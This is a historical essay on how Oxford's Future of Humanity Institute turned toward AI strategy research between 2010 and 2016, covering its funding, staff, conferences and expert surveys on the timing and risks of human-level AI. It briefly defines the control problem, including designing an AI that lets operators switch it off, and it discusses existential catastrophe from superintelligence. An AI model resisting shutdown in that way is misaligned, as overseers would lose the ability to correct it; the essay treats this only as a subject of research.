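# The Future of Humanity Institute's turn toward AI strategy research, 2010–2016

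## FHI before the turn, 2005–2010

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and how new technology might improve or ruin them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. For the first five years its small staff worked mostly on the ethics of enhancing human abilities and on global disasters of many kinds. Between 2010 and 2016 artificial intelligence became its main subject, and FHI researchers helped to build the field now called AI governance, without campaigning for particular laws. Oxford gave them standing and a home, but being part of the university already had drawbacks in the early years.

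The fullest account of that period is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's Final Report. It is an oral history by some of the institute's members, and it warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Sandberg joined in January 2006 and stayed to the end, so he is judging his own work and that of his friends. The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, drew partly on interviews with FHI staff and partly on Sandberg, so where the two accounts agree they may be repeating the same memories. Documents from the time are a better check. A job advertisement, a conference website and some passages from annual reports are still available, and they support Sandberg's account of what the institute worked on and how few people it had.

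### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider class, which the Future of Humanity Institute defined on its 2008 conference website as risk that seriously threatens human well-being on a global scale. Its examples of past global catastrophes included the Black Death and the two World Wars. Humanity recovered from all of these, so none was existential. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

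Three terms for work on AI are easy to confuse. AI safety is technical work on making AI systems do what their makers intend and remain controllable; Bostrom calls its core the control problem. One safety question is how to build a system that lets its operators switch it off even when that would stop it from reaching its goal. AI strategy is the study of how the arrival of advanced AI could go, who would act and how, and what people can do now to improve the outcome. A typical strategy question is whether a developer close to a powerful system makes the world safer or more dangerous by publishing its methods. AI governance, a term that became common from 2017, is research on the rules, institutions and politics of advanced AI, such as which body should inspect developers and what would make rival governments trust its findings. Strategy and governance overlap a good deal, and part of the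 difference is that governance is the later name. Safety and strategy are more clearly distinct, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists them as separate research areas.

Field-building means turning a neglected question into a research area with its own people, agendas, organisations and funding. In Sandberg's view, it starts with convincing other practitioners that a topic deserves study and showing them that progress is possible. Agendas and organisations come next, followed by funding if all goes well.

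### A three-year project

Bostrom came to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow. He had studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience, and his work had no obvious place in any university department. He was a leading transhumanist, part of a loose movement of people who want to use technology to radically extend human lives and abilities. His 2002 paper on existential risks had introduced differential technological development, the idea of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

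The opportunity came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist who wrote more than a hundred books. Ough reports that in 2005 Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Julian Savulescu, a fellow philosopher, had told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and Bostrom put his case to the university's development office. FHI staff liked to tell a story in which Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner, but it is second-hand, and Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

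Very little of Martin's £70 million gift went to FHI. The seed grant was enough to fund a few people for three years. By Sandberg's figures, the grant and its extensions came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than two per cent of the gift. The money paid for a director and, in the early years, only three other salaried researchers.

One of FHI's two parent bodies in Oxford was the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created to run research across the university's faculties. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the School funded FHI directly from its start in 2005 until 2012. FHI was to look out for long-term, overarching issues, while the School's other institutes had specific topics. Ian Goldin, the School's director, wanted every group to be able to explain how its research could make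 a difference, and was willing to pay for contact with policymakers.

The institute's other parent body was the Faculty of Philosophy, which hosted it. In 2009 the blog Moral Machines carried an advertisement, *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), for a two-year research fellowship with a salary between £28,839 and £38,757. The fellow would do independent research, assist Bostrom, and take on examining and administrative duties for the Faculty. FHI's offices were in Littlegate House, a plain office block, next to the philosophers of the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

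### Enhancement, catastrophe and method

On its first website, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". The four people there needed a narrower agenda. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom named three streams of work in a speech at the institute's welcome event: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. He hired researchers to fit these streams. Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to work on the ethics of enhancement, and Rafaela Hillerbrand to work on decisions under risk and uncertainty.

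FHI first worked on human enhancement, largely because there was a grant for it. The European Union funded the ENHANCE project from 2006 to 2008 to examine the ethics and social effects of improving human beings by technical means. FHI and the Uehiro Centre handled the part on cognition, which covered drugs, devices and training that might sharpen memory and thought. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known argument from this period, the "reversal test". Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence must consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If they think it would, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Without such a reason, their objection probably comes from status quo bias.

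The early programme came closest to machine intelligence in its work on whole brain emulation, which would involve scanning a brain's structure in fine detail, translating the scan into a computational model and running the model as software. On 26 and 27 May 2007 FHI brought specialists to Oxford to discuss whether this was feasible, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a "roadmap" of the technical advances it would require. The roadmap helped build a small field by giving scattered specialists a common list of problems, though Sandberg, who is proud of the work, concedes that the field has stayed small.

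From 17 to 20 July 2008, FHI held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. That same year, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. The essays covered asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. People were already working on each of these risks, but mostly did not read one another's work. The book's premise was that the risks had enough in common, in their causes and in the difficulty of estimating them, to be studied as a single subject.

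The third stream dealt with that difficulty of estimation and included some of the small group's most original work. One problem is that nobody is left on a destroyed planet to record it, so the Earth's long survival is weaker evidence than it seems about how often planets are destroyed. In a 2005 paper, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark showed how to correct for this bias and still put an upper limit on the risk.

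Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg took up a different trap in "Probing the Improbable". When experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that their calculation is wrong may be much larger than the figure they arrive at. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | calculation sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | calculation flawed) × P(flawed)

Physicists might put the chance of an accident at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and the chance of an accident given an error is one in a thousand, then the possibility of error adds a one-in-a-million risk. That is a thousand times the physicists' own figure, so it hardly matters how carefully they calculated that figure. The three authors applied this point to fears that particle accelerators might create something that could destroy the planet, and found the earlier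 safety analyses somewhat flawed.

AI was a modest part of FHI's work in these years. Bostrom had been writing about it since 1997, when he estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. It was one of several topics at the 2008 conference, where the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist with no academic post. But the examples of global catastrophic risks that FHI gave on the conference website were volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear accidents, worldwide tyrannies, runaway experiments, climatic changes, cosmic hazards and economic collapse, with no mention of AI. The 2009 job advertisement didn't name AI either. It listed the work areas as catastrophic risks, methodology and rationality, the impacts of future technologies, and the ethics of enhancement. These lists show what FHI thought worth advertising, though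 they are weak evidence of what its staff discussed informally, and "future technologies" could include AI. In FHI's *Archived Papers*, the three technical reports from 2008 are on the conference's risk survey, policy foresight and brain emulation. The first report on controlling an AI, by Stuart Armstrong, dates from 2010.

### Papers that academics would recognise

FHI's researchers could not choose topics by importance alone. Sandberg recalls strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, and research on less relevant subjects done "just to pay the bills". Hiring suffered too, because appointment panels included faculty from outside FHI, who had to be able to understand a candidate's work. When the institute filled a post in 2010, it chose Eric Mandelbaum from more than 170 applicants. He worked mainly on the philosophy of mind and left the following year for an ordinary philosophy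 job.

The group still produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. But its citations went mostly to work on cognitive enhancement. In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Kaj Sotala (2011) counted 59 citations to the 22 journal articles that FHI had selected from 2008–2010. Of these, 39 were to a single survey of cognitive enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg. "Probing the Improbable" came next, with five. The survey had a head start because a draft had been online since 2006, and articles from 2010 had had little time to gather citations by 2011. Still, these numbers would have given a young researcher a clear reason to choose cognitive enhancement as a subject.

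Bostrom gave his own explanation for the spread of topics in a comment on LessWrong, a forum on rationality that grew out of a blog FHI had helped to start in 2006. Another user doubted that extra donations would do much for research on AI risk, since only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be working on it. In his reply, which Sandberg quotes in the Final Report, Bostrom blamed the lack of unrestricted funds and of any guarantee of future money. "We have to chase academic funding pots," he wrote, adding that this forced FHI to do less important work. He thought it would be unfortunate if donors then held that work against the institute. Bostrom was partly asking for money, so he had a motive to blame the grants, but his account fits Sandberg's recollection and Sotala's count.

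A reader of Sotala's post used the annual report for 2008–9 to work out a budget of about £462,000, half from the Martin School and half from private donors. So FHI did have private money, but one philanthropist had given £161,308 of the roughly £231,000 in donations, and one person's gift in one year is a shaky basis for offering a two-year contract. The same reader thought FHI had spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget in 2006–7, but said they might have misread the tables. If the reading is right, hiring was limited by the difficulty of finding and appointing people as well as by money. According to FHI's own report for 2008–10, the institute was understaffed, and Bostrom and Sandberg were its entire research staff for half of those two years.

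The Oxford affiliation was still useful. Over the same two years Bostrom and Sandberg gave policy advice to 23 groups or events, among them the World Economic Forum, the British Home Office and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. They advised occasionally and were not campaigning for particular laws, but so many officials would probably not have consulted two transhumanists without a university behind them.

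Sotala was choosing between FHI and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an independent American group, and judged FHI's record more impressive overall but less focused on AI. A commenter suggested that the two might complement each other, since FHI could draw on the university's prestige but had to be more conservative, while the Singularity Institute had less money and standing but was freer to choose its own direction.

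Carl Shulman, who later wrote papers with Bostrom, estimated the cost of moving FHI towards the subjects it cared about most. A postdoctoral researcher cost about $200,000 for two years, and Shulman guessed that FHI got the equivalent of one Sandberg or Ord from every two or three hires. On those figures, each such researcher cost $400,000 to $600,000, most of the money FHI had available in 2008–9.

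## How AI became the main subject, 2009–2013

In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk, with one chapter planned on AI. He soon found that chapter "getting out of hand", as Sandberg puts it. The dangers of superintelligent systems, especially of AI that could improve itself, went much deeper than he had expected. The chapter became a several-year research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014.

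The turn therefore began with the director's own writing, and the rest of FHI took two or three years to follow. Sandberg is inconsistent about the timing. He writes in one part of the Final Report that AI had been a major focus since the earliest days, and in another that members had discussed the risk for many years but it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research".

The second version fits the evidence from 2010 better. Kaj Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* summarises a report FHI wrote on its own work around that time. FHI listed three events: a workshop on cognitive enhancement, a symposium on the ethics and policy of cognitive enhancement, and a meeting on governing a turbulent world. Two of the three books it highlighted were the hardback and paperback of the same collection, *Human Enhancement*. Bostrom's book was under way by then, but FHI had not yet held an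 event devoted to AI.

By October 2011, a year later, the book's subject had clearly changed, and Bostrom told a student audience in Oxford that he was writing about superintelligence. He was more concerned with how quickly machines would surpass human intelligence if they matched it, and how their makers could keep control of them, than with whether or when they would match it.

### Conferences and first hires

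FHI held its Winter Intelligence Conference at two Oxford colleges from 14 to 17 January 2011. Sandberg calls it the institute's first conference explicitly focused on AI and says the turn toward AI began with it. Bostrom's early manuscript circulated among the participants. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new London company DeepMind.

The Future of Humanity Institute's web page *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes a broad programme intended to bridge philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. Its "big questions" included what holds our experiences together and how to create effective collective intelligence. The philosopher Bryce Huebner spoke about intelligence in groups, and the economist Garett Jones about why a person's cognitive ability seems to benefit society more than it benefits that person. In a session on the future of machine intelligence,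 Moshe Looks of Google described how enormous data sets might produce a statistical kind of intelligence very different from traditional AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the foresight needed to reach safe AI.

The audience was new for an institute in a philosophy faculty. Sandberg and Bostrom polled it at the conference and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They collected 35 forms and put the response rate at about 41 per cent, which implies that some 85 people attended. Sixteen respondents worked in computing, engineering, AI or robotics, and only six in philosophy.

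In September 2011 the Oxford Martin School started its Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology (FutureTech), with Bostrom as director. It was set up to study long-range technological change and the social effects of future "transformative" technologies, a remit that easily covered AI without naming it. FutureTech and FHI shared a director and offices, and people who dealt with them often treated them as one organisation.

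The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates Stuart Armstrong's research fellowship to the same month. Armstrong had already written FHI's first report on controlling an AI, in 2010. Daniel Dewey joined FHI in 2012. Sandberg describes both as technical AI safety researchers, and they were the first people FHI hired for that work.

Other arrivals had different interests. Eric Drexler, best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, came in 2011. The economist Carl Frey worked under FutureTech, where he and Michael Osborne developed a new way to estimate which jobs machines could take over. Their 2013 paper, which reported FutureTech's best-known result, had little to do with superintelligence. It is the origin of the claim that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation. Sandberg calls this claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)".

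Bostrom tried out his drafts on a study group at FHI on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle roughly the range of tasks a person can. Members discussed the manuscript as it grew and wrote papers of their own. In Sandberg's account, FHI formally stated many arguments about AI safety that a small community outside universities had been making for years. Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", for example, set out why great intelligence need not bring good motives.

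From 7 to 11 December 2012, FHI hosted a two-part meeting on artificial general intelligence at St Anne's College. The first part was AGI-12, the fifth conference in an annual series. FHI and FutureTech organised the second part, which dealt with the technology's impacts and risks.

The Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) lists the questions for the second part, including which research directions to avoid and how to ensure scientific rigour in a field that could not run experiments. Participants were also to consider whether they could "lay the foundations to a field" that would study realistic ways of controlling AGI and turn them into security protocols. The organisers promised to publish selected papers in a special volume of an academic journal. The Singularity Institute offered people attending either part a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety.

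This arrangement put people worried about AGI in the same building as people trying to build it, and gave both a reason to write about safety. The announcement on a logicians' mailing list, Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact* (2012), advertised the security expert Bruce Schneier and Margaret Boden, author of a history of cognitive science. FHI later released recordings of five talks, listed in the post *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. Armstrong spoke on predicting AI "or failing to", and Miles Brundage on the limits and risks of machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral principles. The talks by Sandberg and Carl Shulman were about brain emulation, an older interest of FHI's.

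Steve Omohundro, one of the keynote speakers, talked about machines that make their own decisions, such as self-driving vehicles and military drones. In *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012), he called the meeting the first conference on the impacts and risks of AGI. That may be right, but he was an invited speaker, and his description nearly repeats the conference's title.

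In September 2013 FHI hosted another conference, Philosophy and Theory of AI. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had joined through FutureTech, was responsible for much of the success of these meetings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took part, and Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Russell was a valuable ally because he had co-written the standard AI textbook, so nobody could dismiss him as an outsider.

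Seven months later, FHI claimed some credit for Russell's interest. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records what FHI's senior manager considered its main recent achievements. Ó hÉigeartaigh put Bostrom's book on superintelligence first, together with a paper on existential risk. Next came research on AI risk and the effort to make academics and companies aware of it, which he said had led to Russell's active involvement. The claim about Russell needs some caution, because Ó hÉigeartaigh was discussing what FHI could do with more money and Beckstead worked there too. But the order of the list suggests that FHI's priorities had changed, since its report on itself four years earlier had dealt heavily with enhancement.

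### Reasons given then and later

People who were there or wrote about it afterwards give four reasons for the change: AI mattered most, too few people were studying it, work on enhancement had run its course, and AI itself was advancing. The first is best supported by evidence from the time. In June 2011 a LessWrong user asked Bostrom how much of an unrestricted gift would go to subjects that the Singularity Institute's supporters considered important. Bostrom replied that a high fraction would, because the research he would prefer to do with such money "probably coincides pretty well" with what they would choose. Those supporters cared most about AI.

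His colleagues Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave much the same answer the next year, in an exchange that Maxwell (2012) summarised in *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Ó hÉigeartaigh listed machine intelligence first among the areas in which FHI most wanted to expand, before the risks of synthetic biology and the study of surveillance. Armstrong added in the comments that staff would probably work more on AI risk if they no longer had to write grant applications or follow the terms of their current grants so closely.

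All three men were addressing possible donors on a forum where many readers feared AI, so they had a reason to stress it. The answer is more credible because Bostrom was already spending his time on the AI book before anyone offered FHI a large sum for that work.

Documents from the time also suggest that the subject was neglected. The organisers of the 2012 conference talked about laying a field's foundations, so they presumably thought the field did not yet exist. Sandberg later generalised this into a method in which FHI looked for overlooked topics, showed that researchers could make progress on them, and then handed them to others. Events were less tidy than his account suggests, but the principle behind it was old. In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom had described the research agenda as "opportunistic", meaning that FHI would choose questions it could analyse and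 whose answers would do most to help humanity navigate its future.

Sandberg later wrote that academic and public interest in enhancement was still great around 2010, but that the field's likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of AI and global catastrophes. FHI researchers continued some work on the subject. Guy Kahane co-edited another volume on enhancement in March 2011, and Sandberg continued related work. Money may also have contributed to the shift, since the European funding for the ENHANCE project had ended in 2008.

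Progress in AI is the weakest explanation for how the turn began. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that an "AI winter", a period of low activity in the field, was easing in the early 2010s, and that FHI's staff began to spend more time on the technology. There were signs of this at the January 2011 conference, where DeepMind was present and the poll included a question on whether IBM's computer Watson would win a television quiz the following month. But Bostrom had started his book in 2009, and in 2011 he was setting aside the question of when human-level AI would arrive. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers did not then see AI as moving fast. He thinks the surprising advances of the following years vindicated a bet FHI had already made. Those advances do help explain why more AI researchers were willing to come to Oxford and listen.

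### Who paid for it

Sandberg gives the main sums that FHI received before 2016. Together they come to about £4.4 million.

| Source | Period | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | 30% |
| Martin School, FutureTech | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | 27% |
| Private supplement to FutureTech | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | 5% |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | 21% |
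| Other private donors | before 2016 | £760,000 | 17% |

On this reckoning the Martin School paid 57 per cent. Sandberg's own figure is 60 per cent, which is correct for these sums if the £760,000 already includes the £225,000 supplement. He does not list the European money behind ENHANCE, so these percentages are shares of the sums he names, which may not be all that FHI received. Without Amlin, whose project FHI announced only in May 2013, the Martin School's share rises to 72 per cent.

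From 2012 the School funded FHI through FutureTech. In March 2009 James Martin had offered a further $50 million for the School's research if other donors matched it, and they did, so the School also had more to give.

None of these large sums was for AI safety or strategy. Martin wanted Oxford to study the problems of the century, and the School let Bostrom choose which ones to work on, so he could move from enhancement to AI without persuading a funder that superintelligence was a respectable subject. This is good evidence for the value of a university base, although most of the money came from Martin's gift. FHI received large grants for AI research only from 2015, after the conferences and the book's publication.

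Some small donors funded AI work. Alexander Tamas, a technology investor, paid for Dewey's fellowship. Shulman had pointed out in 2011 that a donor could have FHI create a post specifically for machine intelligence and then follow the holder's work, and Tamas's gift worked this way. But private money would not have paid for much research by itself. Beckstead recorded that a year of a researcher's time cost about £77,000, including travel, conferences and administration, so £760,000 would have paid for one researcher for about ten years.

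FHI could afford only a partial change of subject. In November 2012 it had seven full-time researchers, more than ever before, but it was paying both Armstrong and Sandberg from unassigned funds until it could find grants for them. Its first AI safety hire therefore depended for a time on spare money. At about the same time, FHI advertised a post and wanted to hire four of the applicants, but could afford only one.

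By April 2014 the budget had reached about £700,000 a year and paid for twelve staff, nine of them researchers. More than 80 per cent of the money came from two large projects, apparently FutureTech and Amlin, given their end dates of August 2015 and April 2016. Only Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. Their colleagues were under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". FHI had about £100,000 in reserve and no guaranteed grant income after April 2016.

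The Amlin project is an example of such a constraint. Most insurers use the same few complex models to estimate their losses from hurricanes and other disasters. If one of these models is wrong, many companies will make the same mistake and may fail together, much as banks did in the financial crisis of 2007–8. Amlin asked FHI whether shared models created this danger. The researchers studied how insurers think and learn from one another, and in 2015 they produced a scoring system for the risk.

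Sandberg believes the Amlin collaboration was the first with industry in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. The work was useful and close to FHI's earlier paper on errors in risk calculations, but he admits that it was "not a natural fit". FHI later passed it on to another Oxford institute. If Amlin's £0.9 million arrived evenly over three years, insurance research brought in over two-fifths of FHI's budget in 2014, when AI was already its main subject.

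### The Singularity Institute and Cambridge

Outsiders were slow to see FHI as an AI group. Sotala published his comparison of FHI with the Singularity Institute in September 2011, the month FutureTech started, so he was judging FHI as it was before FutureTech. The two differed greatly in academic standing. He found 15 papers by the Singularity Institute from 2008–2010, and other writers had cited only one of them, and only once. Money explains little of this difference, since the Singularity Institute took in $628,000 in 2009, against roughly $711,000 for FHI in the year to September 2009, and for a time the two had similar numbers of paid staff.

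The Singularity Institute did better with the wider public. LessWrong had more than a million visitors by the end of 2010, and one of the institute's annual Singularity Summits drew close to a thousand people. In the discussion on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, one reader observed that the two were converging, as FHI had started with academic respect and moved towards existential risk, while the Singularity Institute had focused on that risk from the start and was now seeking respect.

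Bostrom also thought the two institutes complemented each other. He told the student audience in October 2011 that a university group could more easily recruit postdoctoral researchers and reach policymakers, while the Singularity Institute could hire people without the usual credentials. FHI also hosted a week-long mathematics workshop in November 2013 led by the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

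Both groups had a part in the next university centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype, founded it in 2012. In a telephone conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Tallinn said the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of making AI friendly to his attention. He added that AI developers were not necessarily aware of the problem, and supported this by quoting what Looks had said at FHI's conference in January 2011.

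FHI's main contribution to CSER was Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had joined FHI in 2011 and became CSER's founding executive director while still working in Oxford. Sandberg calls him instrumental in establishing the centre. FHI also gave advice and had shown by example that a great university could house such a subject. CSER was not FHI's creation, however, since Price and Rees brought their own standing at Cambridge and Tallinn provided the first £60,000.

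Even with these founders, the new centre grew slowly. In September 2013, according to Open Philanthropy (2013), CSER was still in development, with a board, one employee and some grant applications. The European Research Council had nearly funded a large proposal but turned it down. In April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh was increasing his time at CSER from 30 to 80 per cent. Its founders were already advising policymakers and holding workshops, but its research programmes had not begun. A donor had promised £50,000 a year for three years, and CSER was looking for another £20,000 a year to hire its first postdoctoral researcher.

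## Expert surveys and a model of AI races, 2011–2014

The organisers of the December 2012 conference in Oxford had asked how a field that could not run experiments could still be rigorous. FHI's researchers found two partial answers. They surveyed specialists about when human-level AI would arrive and how it would turn out, and they made a small mathematical model of developers racing to build it. Neither is much use for predicting what will happen, but other academics could check the response rates and the assumptions, and they found some faults.

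### The conference poll of 2011

FHI's first survey was a paper form that Sandberg and Bostrom gave to participants at the January 2011 conference. It defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents had to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress and name the years by which they would "assign a 10%/50%/90% chance of the development of human-level machine intelligence", or answer "never".

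The median answers were 2028 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2150 for a 90 per cent chance. For the 50 per cent date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two of the 35 respondents implied that such a machine was impossible.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how good or bad the consequences would be. Many people put a lot of weight on both "extremely good" and "extremely bad", so the split was mostly within individual answers rather than between optimists and pessimists. These answers were published only as a chart, so the poll has no headline figure for the chance of a bad outcome.

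They warned readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", because the sample was small and made up of people who had chosen to attend the conference. The respondents' median estimate was a 64.5 per cent chance that IBM's Watson would win its television quiz, and it won within a month. One correct, mildly confident prediction about the following month is no guide to how well the same people could predict 2050.

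### Four groups of specialists

The next survey was larger and reached people outside FHI's circle. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people in four groups to fill in an online form (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. The second had attended the two AGI meetings that FHI hosted in December 2012. The third was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

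Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have put some people off or tied the survey to one camp. Instead they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to say by what year they "would see a (10% / 50% / 90%) probability for such HLMI to exist".

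| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Average probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI meetings, Oxford | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

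The 31 per cent in the last column is an average probability, not the share of experts who expected things to go badly. Each respondent divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, and the figure combines the average amounts they put on "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Existential catastrophe alone received 18 per cent on average, but only 8 per cent from the most cited authors.

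The survey also asked how soon HLMI would lead to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave this a 10 per cent chance of happening within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. For the thirty-year figure, the AGI group's median was 90 per cent and the most cited authors' median was 50 per cent.

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts thought superintelligence was likely in a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and said this was reason enough to study its impact. They also made a more modest argument that does not depend on the survey. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

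### Who answered, and how well experts predict

Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended events that Müller or FHI had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. The AGI group alone supplied 42 per cent of the replies, and people who travel to a conference on building general AI probably think it can be built. The AGI group's 50 per cent date was 2040, the same as the pooled date, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The pooled result was therefore sooner and gloomier than the view of the most cited authors. Still, the dates differed by only ten years, and the most cited authors did not dismiss the risk, giving a bad outcome an average probability of 21 per cent.

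The low response rate is a more serious weakness. Seventy-one of the 100 most cited authors did not answer. The invitation said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have discouraged sceptics from replying. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had published a well-known critique of AI in 1972, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

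Müller and Bostrom checked for this problem by pressing 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered, and their answers gave no sign that the majority who did not respond expected HLMI later. But three answers are weak evidence, and someone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the survey was unlikely to be among them. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" out of their averages. Twenty-eight answers to the 90 per cent question were "never", so 2075 is the median only among people who named a year.

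Müller and Bostrom also published very different answers from another group, surveyed at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference that many prominent AI researchers attended. Of 123 participants, 41 per cent thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. This was a harder test than carrying out most professions, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

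Even a perfect sample would help only if experts could forecast AI. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. The most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom knew of this tendency, and the pooled date from their own survey was 27 years away when they finished collecting answers.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read one column as showing whether a person was an expert, when it showed whether the prediction rested on expert authority. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made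 an error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. AGI researchers had placed 54 per cent of their predictions between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. The data were sparse, but they suggest that the large group of AGI researchers in the 2012–2013 survey moved its results towards earlier dates. The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it does not show that experts forecast well.

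### What happened to the dates

Later surveys drew on a much wider pool. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley where Katja Grace works, surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,778 responses to the last of these, and AI Impacts put the response rate at 15 per cent. The surveys used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

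The wording of the question affected the answers as much as the year of the survey. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a date for a given probability, as in FHI's surveys, put the 50 per cent date 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given date put it 34 years away. The combined date was 2047 for automating all tasks but 2116 for automating all occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. Seventeen years from 2023 is 2040, the same date as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but with such large framing effects the match could easily be luck.

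Concern about disaster also persisted in the larger surveys. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These figures are shares of respondents, so they are not directly comparable with FHI's 31 per cent, which is an average.

Objections like Dreyfus's continued. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because of how it framed its questions. Researchers at University College London asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and more than 4,000 AI researchers answered. Few mentioned existential risk, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* An open question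 records what comes to mind first, and a person can worry most about misinformation while still giving extinction a 10 per cent chance. But FHI's questionnaire showed every respondent the words "existential catastrophe", which may well have raised the probabilities they gave.

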